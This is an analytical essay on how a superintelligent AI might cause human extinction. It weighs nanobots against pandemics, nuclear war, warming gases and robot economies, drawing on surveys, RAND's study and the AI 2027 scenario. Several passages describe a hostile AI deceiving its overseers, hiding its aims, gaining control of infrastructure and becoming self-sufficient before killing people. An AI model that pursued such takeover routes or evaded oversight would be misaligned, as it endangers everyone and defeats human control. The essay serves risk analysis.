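| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

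The participants thought nanotechnology weapons, engineered pandemics and nuclear wars equally likely to kill a billion people. They put the chance of extinction at half the chance of a billion deaths for nanotechnology weapons, a fifth for engineered pandemics and a tenth for nuclear wars. These ratios are rough because they compare medians from separate questions, but they suggest that participants thought a catastrophe that killed a billion people would be more likely to kill everyone if nanotechnology weapons caused it. Participants also considered a nanotechnology accident only a tenth as likely as a nanotechnology weapon to cause extinction, which fits Drexler's and Freitas's view that grey goo would have to be made deliberately.

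A survey participant who expected a superintelligence to kill everyone with nanobots could have counted those deaths under AI, under nanotechnology weapons, or both. The two figures of 5 per cent therefore can't be added together, and neither is an estimate of the chance that an AI would use nanobots.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, although some participants may have left a line blank because they thought the chance was zero. If there were as many of these participants as there were people who wrote down a number, the true median would have been close to zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophic risks are also more likely than other scientists to worry about them, and few of the attendees were probably chemists who had tried to place atoms with a microscope. Nanotechnology was prominent in this circle at the time.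 Bostrom had ranked its misuse first among sudden extinction risks in 2002, and a book on catastrophic risks that he co-edited in 2008 included a chapter on nanotechnology co-written by Phoenix.

*12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015), a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation, gave a 0.01 per cent chance that nanotechnology would permanently end civilisation or kill everyone within a century. That is 500 times lower than the 2008 median for nanotechnology weapons, although Armstrong worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom. No discovery in those seven years could justify a change of that size, so the gap mostly shows how little evidence there is behind the estimates.

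Larger and more careful forecasting exercises have since covered AI but not nanotechnology. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting events. They estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered and natural diseases, and natural disasters such as asteroids, and from all causes together. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent for AI and 1 per cent overall. The AI experts' median for AI was 3 per cent, and the median overall figure among all the experts was 6 per cent. The superforecasters' medians for the named causes add up to only about half of their overall figure. The difference might partly reflect unlisted dangers such as nanotechnology, but medians from separate questions don't have to add up, so it is weak evidence.

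AI Impacts put similar questions to 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10 per cent for a narrower version of the question, which covered only cases in which humans fail to control advanced AI. Different people answered the two versions, but the gap suggests that the wording affects the answers as much as the respondents' beliefs do. Respondents were also asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved. One was a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, for example by developing and using powerful weapons, which respondents could have taken to mean nanobots, viruses or missiles.

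Even a survey about the details of an AI catastrophe didn't ask what weapon would be used. For their *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett received answers from 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. The respondents divided the probability of a catastrophe among scenarios that included a single AI rapidly taking over, a gradual loss of control, war and deliberate misuse, and no scenario came close to a majority. These categories describe how people might lose control, and nearly all of them could happen with or without nanobots.

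One exception is the forecasting website Metaculus, which has asked its users whether nanotechnology will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs this century. Users choose which questions to answer and will probably never learn whether they were right about this one, so their forecast has much the same weakness as the Oxford survey.

### Estimates that name no route

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after four months and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, agreed and put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. News outlets around the world reported his estimate, which was not tied to any particular method of killing.

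An estimate like Hubinger's can be sensible without listing the weapons an AI might use, just as a doctor can judge an operation risky without knowing which complication will occur. But it isn't evidence for nanobots, because someone could give the nanobot route no chance and still agree with Hubinger. Suppose, for illustration, that nanobots accounted for one percentage point of a 10 per cent risk. Proving them impossible would then lower the total by at most that one point, and by less if an AI that couldn't use nanobots might use another method instead.

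Conversely, someone who thinks a superintelligence could build nanobots might give extinction a low probability because they expect such an AI to be friendly or never to exist. Headline estimates combine beliefs about timing, human precautions, and an AI's motives and physical capabilities, and only the last has much to do with nanotechnology.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In June 2015 Open Philanthropy published a review of atomically precise manufacturing as a possible cause to fund. The review is more useful than any of the surveys because it gives reasons as well as conclusions. Open Philanthropy described the investigation as shallow. Its staff interviewed five people and did not try to judge the technical arguments themselves.

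Official assessments have found no scientific consensus on whether the technology is feasible even in principle. The most thorough came from a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, at Congress's request. The committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but didn't regard them as a reliable basis for prediction. It thought nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies such systems would eventually reach. It also found Drexler's work hard to assess because it was neither ordinary science, which seeks new knowledge, nor ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

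Britain's Royal Society found "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in published research, and no interest in them from mainstream scientists or industry. But its report gave the subject only two pages, which cited the letters between Drexler and Smalley, a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of Whitesides. Open Philanthropy also thought the criticism was aimed at tiny mobile assemblers, so it might not apply to factories.

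Open Philanthropy chose to review manufacturing in factories partly because Drexler considered his case for it stronger than his case for mobile assemblers. It interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, who worked on brain technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and advised Open Philanthropy on science. They generally found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing could work in principle, but their qualified support was for a technology that might fill a desktop. The extinction scenario involves nanobots, which would have to fit comparable abilities into something the size of a bacterium, and Drexler was less sure about that.

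Two of the experts doubted particular steps. Moriarty expected the technology to work only with a limited range of materials, which may not contradict Drexler, who had a limited range in mind. Jones doubted that anyone could use "soft" machines made of biological molecules to develop "hard" ones, which was the path Drexler favoured. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, another copy of the review, describes Drexler's idea for a first device, a kind of 3D printer that would assemble itself from biological molecules in a liquid. Light would control tiny motors that moved the printing head about a nanometre at a time. Drexler accepted that the device would be too floppy to position small molecules precisely. Yudkowsky's 2022 story begins similarly, with proteins that assemble themselves and then build something harder, so Jones's doubt applies to its central step too.

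Drexler and Phoenix thought that a version powerful enough to be dangerous, or to change society, might be possible within a decade if people invested heavily and agreed on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. Drexler blamed slow progress on the lack of agreement about whether the technology could work, while Jones thought it was slow mainly because the science is hard. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would make the field considerably larger. CBN's C$220 million project is about that size, worth roughly US$165 million when the Canadian government announced its support in 2019. Its modest results so far support Jones's view, although they come from one company working mostly in private rather than from a larger field.

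The interviewees thought it extremely unlikely that a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities would surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless somebody ran a secret "Manhattan Project". CBN was hardly a Manhattan Project, and its results were harmless, but its history shows that people who follow the published research can miss a privately funded programme. The company had been working for about six years when a well-informed critic described diamondoid mechanosynthesis as nearly dead, and it published its results two years later.

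The interviewees were not very worried about grey goo. Phoenix thought somebody would probably try to make it eventually, but he and Drexler thought other dangers were more likely and would arrive much sooner. Jones and Marblestone considered it distant and perhaps unlikely. Open Philanthropy was more concerned about factories that could quickly make drones or uranium-enrichment centrifuges, about an arms race between states, and about terrorists with their own factory. It concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk. These judgements are about people using the technology, so they are weaker evidence about the risk from a hostile AI.

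### What official lists name instead

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts with the backing of over 30 countries, is the closest thing to an official scientific view of AI risk. Its chapters on misuse cover crime and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Other chapters cover unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy, but none is devoted to nanotechnology. An AI that turns against people would fall under the chapter on loss of control, which concentrates on whether AI systems are developing the abilities and tendencies that would make this possible.

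AI companies' safety frameworks take a similar approach. The versions that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2025 had no separate category for nanotechnology. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. Google DeepMind's list included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and AIs that might undermine human control. Anthropic set thresholds for the same four kinds of weapon and for automated AI research.

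OpenAI said that to become one of its categories, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either too sudden or too permanent to put right afterwards. Nanobots would meet most of these conditions if they were possible, but the risk would be hard to measure. Evaluators can test whether a model helps someone with the steps of making a known virus, but they can't grade a model's plan for a replicator because nobody knows what a correct plan would look like.

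The frameworks may cover nanobots indirectly. An AI able to invent them in a few years would almost certainly pass the thresholds for automating AI research long before it finished, so a company that takes those thresholds seriously doesn't need to know which weapon the AI would eventually choose. But no one would be looking for early signs of this weapon, such as unusual skill at designing proteins that build other things.

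*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* that assessed 17 threats to health this century. Nanotechnology was not among them. The commission judged that two of the 17, malicious AI (including the use of AI to create biological weapons) and nuclear war followed by famine, had "extinction potential", though with a low probability. The other 15 included natural pandemics, climate change, smoking and obesity. Obesity had the largest avoidable burden, equal to about 46 COVID-19 pandemics by 2100.

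### Why a missing entry proves little

The Lancet commission excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes because a major impact or eruption is very unlikely this century. It excluded mirror life because nobody has created it and it is too early to quantify the danger. Dozens of leading scientists consider mirror bacteria a grave threat, so their exclusion from the report does not imply that they are harmless. Nanobots would be excluded for the same reasons as mirror life, however likely it is that they are possible.

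The omission of nanobots from a list of this kind should change a reader's estimate of the danger only slightly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that nanobots are a serious danger. Because such lists favour measurable risks, the reader expects a list to omit nanobots 80 per cent of the time even if they are a serious danger, and 95 per cent of the time if they are not. On learning that a list omits them, the reader should lower the estimate to about 8.6 per cent. Five such lists would lower it to about 4.5 per cent if they were compiled independently. In practice the authors read one another's work, and many of them need measurable risks for the same practical reasons, so the true effect is smaller.

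The omission of nanobots from recent lists would be stronger evidence if they had been examined and rejected for stated reasons, as asteroids were by the commission. The National Academy of Sciences examined the technology and reached no firm conclusion. The Royal Society rejected it after a two-page discussion. The long record of failed forecasts is a better reason for doubt than either the omission or the Royal Society's discussion.

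Inclusion on a list is also weak evidence. Bostrom's 2002 list and the 2008 Oxford survey put nanotechnology at or near the top when laboratories had achieved less than they have now. It later fell down such lists, though no one had found a fatal flaw in the idea. In the meantime, engineered viruses and capable AI models had become real enough to study, and they drew more of the attention.

### The public debate of September 2026

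Coxon's resignation led many journalists to ask how AI could kill everyone. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, recalls the headlines that had prepared the public for the question. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Anthropic's systems had broken into computers at three organisations, an AI had created viruses not found in nature, and chatbots had told scientists how to make biological weapons. These stories were all about software or biology. There was no comparable news about nanotechnology, because a few carbon atoms on a silicon chip don't alarm the public.

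*A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, mentions AI turning the Earth into paperclip factories but calls this a thought experiment. It then discusses nuclear war, engineered diseases and AIs that act without permission. It adds that many researchers worry less about AI deciding to end humanity than about people using AI to wipe out their enemies.

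Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, ranked five scenarios in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, none of which is an attack by nanobots. He considered the vaguest and least probable to be the argument that humans can't know what a superintelligence would do, any more than a dog could imagine nuclear war, followed by the paperclip-making AI. The other three, according to the Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, are engineered pandemics, nuclear miscalculation and social disruption through misinformation.

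Walsh ranks more precise scenarios as more probable, but adding detail can't make an event more probable. "AI kills everyone with an engineered virus" can't be more likely than "AI kills everyone somehow". His first scenario covers every route that nobody has thought of, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that those routes together are less probable than misinformation.

Walsh's more interesting objection is that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power. He argues that anyone who wanted to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission and would face public outcry, lawsuits and activists blocking the bulldozers. This is a good explanation of why clever people don't rule the world, and it would apply to an AI that had to work through human institutions. But Yudkowsky's nanobots are meant to remove this obstacle, because a machine that builds itself out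 of air and sunlight needs no permit or bulldozer. Walsh's argument is therefore only as strong as the case against such machines, or against any other quick way to do without human cooperation.

### Ridicule and the sense of unreality

People ridiculed nanotechnology long before anyone connected it with hostile AI. When Drexler's ideas first became known, Calvin Quate, a Stanford engineer who helped invent the atomic force microscope, said that nobody should take him seriously because "He's too far out." A Hewlett-Packard researcher called him a flake, and others compared his work to science fiction. Most of these remarks contained no technical objection. Whitesides was more thoughtful. Asked in effect whether the devices would work if somebody could build them, he answered "Maybe", and said that the hardest question was how to make them. He thought that the term "assembler" only gave a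 name to something nobody knew how to do.

The AI scenario has inherited this reputation. Émile Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of the movement that worries about AI extinction, has ridiculed the scenario. In the Associated Press article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI on frontier risks, says of doomsday arguments in general, "I think they're sci-fi". He thinks they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and help AI companies recruit staff. President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax". A story about diamond bacteria that ride the jet stream and kill everyone on a timer is easy to mock, and readers who laugh at it may not go on to consider an engineered virus.

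However, strangeness is a poor test of truth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written about how AI risk can feel unreal even to people who accept the arguments. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he argues that people who can already tell they will be more frightened once powerful AI is in front of them should be more frightened now, because a rational person who can predict which way new evidence will move their beliefs should have moved them already. The events of 2026 fit his point fairly well. AIs breaking into other companies' computers sounded like science fiction a few years earlier, and many people became worried only when it happened.

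Carlsmith's argument supports the nanobot scenario less than it supports the general case. It applies to people who expect the evidence to arrive and are waiting for it to feel real, not to those who have looked at the chemistry and expect replicators to keep failing. These skeptics doubt the scenario because forecasts have been missed and experiments have been difficult, which would be good reasons for doubt even if the scenario sounded ordinary.

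People who worry about AI must decide whether to keep telling the nanobot story, and both choices draw criticism. Coxon wrote after resigning that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity, and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". If they decline to give an example, critics such as Walsh complain of an annoying paradox in which only a superintelligence could know the answer. If they give one, specialists can attack its details and everyone else can call it science fiction. A critic may also suspect that they will switch to another example whenever one fails, making their claim unfalsifiable.

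A nanobot example is vivid, explains how an AI could do without human workers, and shows that a superintelligence might use something that doesn't exist yet. But listeners have to accept two unfamiliar technologies at once, and chemists and physicists, whose support would be valuable, are the most likely to notice the weak steps. Open Philanthropy's experts couldn't agree on whether diamond-like machines would ever develop from biological ones, so a speaker who presents this route as the obvious plan is claiming more than the field knows. An engineered virus is easier to defend to sceptics because viruses exist, though it doesn't explain how the AI would keep its power stations running once everyone was dead.

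The choice of example probably matters more for persuading people than for making policy. Klare reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to quickly disable systems that behave recklessly. Bernie Sanders has called for an agreement with China to ban superintelligent AI. A legislator could support either proposal without an opinion about nanobots.

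## Rapid routes to extinction that need no nanotechnology

An AI that set out to kill people would not need to invent a new kind of weapon. Nine countries own nuclear warheads, and biologists can already alter viruses. It is much less obvious that such weapons could kill everyone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is one of the few studies to examine the question. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published it in May 2025.

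### RAND's attempt to find a plan that works

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes the study, which he led and worked on with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might cause extinction. They didn't consider whether an AI would want to, and they didn't count a catastrophe as extinction if enough people survived to rebuild the population.

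The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change, three dangers commonly regarded as possible causes of extinction. This kept the work close to established science, but it also means the study doesn't test the nanobot scenario. Vermeer mentions nanotechnology only when describing the most extreme claims about AI.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could fire all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. Spread evenly over the Earth's land, each warhead would have to cover an area larger than Jamaica. Indirect effects would also fall short, because bombing the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. According to ABC News, the team judged that strict safeguards currently prevent an AI from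 firing the weapons, but that this could change if governments gave AI a part in nuclear decisions or an AI broke into the systems involved.

Engineered pathogens worried the team more. It couldn't establish that they were likely to cause extinction, but it couldn't rule this out either. Vermeer thinks designed pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. The main difficulty is reaching everyone, because some communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them some other way. The AI-designed viruses announced so far infect only bacteria, and humans, not an AI, were in charge of the attack RAND outlined.

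The result for climate change was more surprising. Carbon dioxide alone would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual output of plastic, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" that might disprove the original hypothesis. The team was also unsure what AI would contribute. Someone would have to run an enormous chemical industry and conceal both its products and their effects. Making 300 million tonnes over twenty years would require 15 million tonnes a year, and atmospheric scientists already monitor such gases.

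The team concluded that an AI would need to meet four conditions, whichever weapon it chose. It would have to intend to cause extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after its human maintainers were dead. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four, perhaps without meaning to. The commentary still opposes halting AI development, because people value the benefits, and recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting gases that warm the planet and watching more closely for pandemics.

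The requirement for a deliberate aim is reasonable for these three weapons, since nobody makes hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas by accident. But the requirement may not apply to an AI with a huge industry of its own. The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds several gaps in Yudkowsky and Soares's book but accepts their claim that most large projects a superintelligence might undertake would kill people as a side effect, for instance by using up the oxygen in the air. Such an AI would not need to hunt for the last survivors, because no habitable place would be left.

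### The last survivors

Killing every person is far harder than causing the worst catastrophe in history. Killing 99 per cent of people would leave about 82 million, roughly the population of Germany. Killing 99.99 per cent would leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer's team thought a few thousand people could eventually restore the species. By that standard, even a death rate of 99.9999 per cent would not be enough to cause extinction, since about 8,200 people would survive.

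But those survivors might not last. If 99.99 per cent of a city of a million people died, the remaining hundred would have to find food, clean water and one another. The RAND report acknowledges that a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that an attacker could combine several methods so that no single one had to kill everyone. Both points make extinction somewhat more likely than the separate findings suggest.

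The Existential Risk Observatory raised a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, arguing that those who seize power seldom need to kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". The organisation also complained that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three familiar methods.

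This reply is strong if the AI already controls food, energy and weapons, because it could then spend decades looking for isolated communities, and RAND's calculations about a single attack would no longer matter much. The Dutch example is less convincing, because a large army supported the bombers and most Dutch people could expect to live if they surrendered. People who knew that an AI intended to kill them all would have no reason to surrender. The AI would therefore have to hide its intentions or have enough forces to defeat people who never stopped resisting.

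One reader objected that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND was studying ways to cause extinction, not ways to take power. Another wanted a concrete example of how an AI would do it. In the best-known recent example, which was already available, the AI takes control first and kills people later.

### How AI 2027 ends

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival to build superintelligence. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and has two endings, one in which people slow down and remain in control, and a "race" ending in which everyone dies.

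The race ending begins when a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI called Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against its makers. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and the successor wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. By December 2027 it could perhaps launch a coup, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it keeps working through existing institutions. It convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI tells leaders in Beijing the same about America. Both countries set up special industrial zones and let AI plan them. Workers flock there for the high pay, and the AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories.

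By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. The two AIs then negotiate a peace treaty that replaces them both with a single system. This system is supposed to serve humanity but inherits their aims. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and people trust it more each week that it doesn't betray them. In mid-2030, when humans get in the way of its expansion, it releases biological weapons in major cities. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. The robots keep building and spread through the solar system.

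Nanobots play no part in these deaths. Robots reach isolated survivors and maintain the infrastructure afterwards, the two jobs that made RAND's team doubtful. Humanity also loses control about two and a half years before it dies, so the AI has plenty of time to prepare.

Making a million robots a month, as the story describes, would not take an impossible amount of manufacturing. Car factories make around 90 million vehicles a year, and 12 million robots the weight of an adult would weigh less than 1 per cent as much. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare the switch to making robots with the Second World War, when car factories began making tanks and planes. The speed of the increase is a bigger problem for the story. Manufacturers now make perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If output doubled annually, it would take about ten years to reach a million a month, and the story depends on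 superintelligent planners getting there much faster.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a different doubt in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that "bio doom" was far from certain because defenders would have advanced AI too, while the story gives its benefits to only one side. He also suggested that individuals should have AIs that run on their own machines and are loyal to them.

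Kokotajlo answered in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Some academics or small companies might work out how to do it for a human-level AI in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's AI might sabotage their work. Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could tell by 2028 if an AI was loyal. Kokotajlo's answer is consistent with the scenario, but in giving it he concedes a good deal to Buterin, because the biological attack succeeds when the AIs have already captured the governments, armies and laboratories that would normally resist it. Someone who expects several capable AIs to remain on humanity's side should consider the same attack much less likely to succeed.

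### The people an AI depends on

Like AI Impacts, the RAND report warns that an AI could doom itself by killing too many people, because the infrastructure it now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Power stations would stop first, some within hours or days. Chips would last longer. If one in twenty failed each year, 60 per cent would still work after ten years, so an AI with its own electricity could survive for a long time without a chip factory. But it would eventually need one, along with the mines, chemical plants and transport that supply it.

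An AI indifferent to its own survival could ignore this problem, but it would then be less likely to kill everyone. Suppose it released a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people and then lost power. The remaining 800,000 would be in a desperate position, but the AI could no longer hunt them down. For the weapons RAND examined, an AI that wants to be sure of killing everyone therefore has a reason to become self-sufficient first, even if it does not value its own survival.

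Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, turned this idea into a forecasting target in January 2026. She defines AIs as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first they might do this by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. They would also have to deal with pollution from their factories and solar storms that can damage power grids.

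In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains how far away this is. If all the people in any major industry stopped work today, output would fall to zero, however many machines it had. Tractors hugely increase a harvest but can't produce one on their own. She calls the point at which machines could just barely continue by themselves "adequacy". She expects AI to reach it in AI research within a couple of years, and only later in the production of chips and electricity.

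The rapid routes differ more in whether they solve this problem than in how deadly they are:

| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Could it replace human workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Very unlikely by itself | No |
| Engineered pathogens | Perhaps, with further attacks on survivors | No |
| Extreme warming gases | Yes, if someone could make enough | No |
| General-purpose robots | Perhaps, in very large numbers | Yes, if they could do all physical work |
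| Self-replicating nanobots | Perhaps, if anyone can build them | Yes, if their advocates are right |

None of the first three rows describes a complete plan for an AI that intends to survive. *AI 2027* describes one by combining biological weapons with robots. In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, the same machines kill people and do the work the AI needs to survive.

### Why human labour is hard to replace

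In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robots and self-driving cars, disagree about when AI could manage without humans. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

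Lee's pessimism comes partly from experience. Six years earlier he had visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them is now far bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't think they needed a major breakthrough. He suspects they were held back by thin profits and the need for repairs and human help. Similarly, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

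Robots that replaced people entirely would need much better bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can hold an object firmly without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot properly. Other sensors might make up for this, as radar and laser scanners make up for the weaknesses of cameras in self-driving cars.

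Lee considers durability just as important. With food and rest, a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. An AI that needed ten million robots would have to replace half a million a year if each lasted twenty years. If each broke down every week, the AI would have to make 520 million repairs or replacements a year, and the robots might spend most of their time fixing other robots.

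Many jobs are also scattered and irregular. People climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and fix whatever goes wrong in a particular mine in Chile. A machine may do 99 per cent of such a job, but a person still has to do the rest. Lee expects companies to keep combining cheap specialised machines with a few human workers, because this usually costs less than building a robot that can do everything. Much of the knowledge these jobs require has never been written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

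Cotra replies that robots' brains are probably a bigger obstacle than their bodies, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and better AI could make the existing ones useful. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* describes a faster version of this change, in which AI soon learns to control robots well and companies rush to build billions of them. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, factories would have made about ten million robots in total after ten years. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people, so ten million robots would be close to the low end of her range.

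She also expects companies to train AI on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers, because they can't get enough chips and automation would help them build more factories. Lee doubts automation would bring large gains, because he thinks the routine work in those factories is probably automated already and the remaining workers mainly fix machines. Cotra's other answer is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

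This is plausible for any single task, but an industrial economy depends on a great many tasks. Suppose a chip factory needs 300 different supplies, and robots have a 99 per cent chance of keeping each one going. The chance that none of them fails is about 5 per cent. The AI could stockpile parts and find substitutes, and its existing chips would give it years to do this. But if it had misjudged something essential, there would be no people to help.

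Lee's evidence has a weakness too. His examples are companies that stopped short of full automation because it was unprofitable, and an AI preparing to survive without people would not care whether a robot cost more than a human worker. But it would still have to persuade people to build unprofitable robots, at least until it had its own factories.

An AI might also want to keep some people alive. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do, much as in the industrial zones of *AI 2027*. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes people would refuse. He thinks it would need perhaps tens of millions of workers, because the jobs are spread around the world. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. The difference matters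 because an AI could recruit or coerce a few thousand people much more easily than tens of millions. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of production behind AI and track how many people it still needs.

### Robots or replicators

A robot economy grows by using robots to build more robots and the factories that make them. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then take over and copy themselves about once a year, and nanotechnology comes last. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* also estimates a doubling time of about a year, using tables that record what each industry buys from the others, and finds that this holds even with heavy regulation. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to *The industrial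 explosion*.

*AI 2027* supports its similar estimate by noting that today's car factories produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. It argues that growth could eventually become much faster, since some insects and plants double in weeks and bacteria in hours. It suggests that an advanced robot economy could resemble a new kind of algae spreading across the oceans, at which point there would no longer be a clear line between robots and nanotechnology.

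Small differences in doubling time have a large effect on how long an AI would need people. Suppose its machines can do a thousandth of the work it needs, so that they must double about ten times:

| Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 6 years (robots recently) | 60 years |
| 1 year (self-copying robot factories) | 10 years |
| 3 weeks (very advanced robots) | 7 months |
| 1 hour (replicators) | 10 hours |

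A single replicator the weight of a bacterium, doubling about once an hour, would become a million tonnes of machines after 80 doublings, or a little over three days. Limits on sunlight and materials would slow this growth at some point, and the replicators would be useless to the AI unless they could also make electricity and computers. If they could, the AI would no longer have to wait years for human workers to build its factories. This is the most important thing nanotechnology adds to the argument that AI could cause human extinction, because although an AI has other ways to kill people, nobody has proposed another way for it to replace human workers so soon.

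The table leaves out the time needed to invent the machines. If a superintelligence took two years to develop replicators, it would stop needing human workers about eight years sooner than with robots that double annually, but if it took twelve years, the robots would be ready first. While developing replicators, it would still depend on people for laboratories and electricity, unless robots had already taken over. This may be why several writers put nanotechnology late in the process. It is the last stage in *The industrial explosion*, Sable develops it only after the robots have taken over, and Cotra imagines AIs running inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines at the end of a long period of growth.

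Cotra describes two paths to self-sufficient AI, one through humanoid robots and the other straight from superintelligence to nanobots. She thinks it is hard to show that the second is very unlikely. It might begin with an AI directing people and robots in a biology laboratory, and produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AIs would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

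The longer a hostile AI needs people, the more time they have to discover it. If they had a 10 per cent chance of doing so each year, the AI would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice for one year but only a 35 per cent chance of escaping it for ten. The yearly chance would probably change, however. In *AI 2027* it falls because people become more trusting and the AI gains influence over the officials who might investigate it.

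A slow build-up of robots would be easy to see, but people might not object to it. Robots that build houses and care for the elderly would be popular, and their owners could not know that the robots were also preparing for a world without people. RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise about an AI that controls robots and critical infrastructure. Participants wanted better ways to analyse AI and cyberattacks quickly, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed plan before any crisis began.

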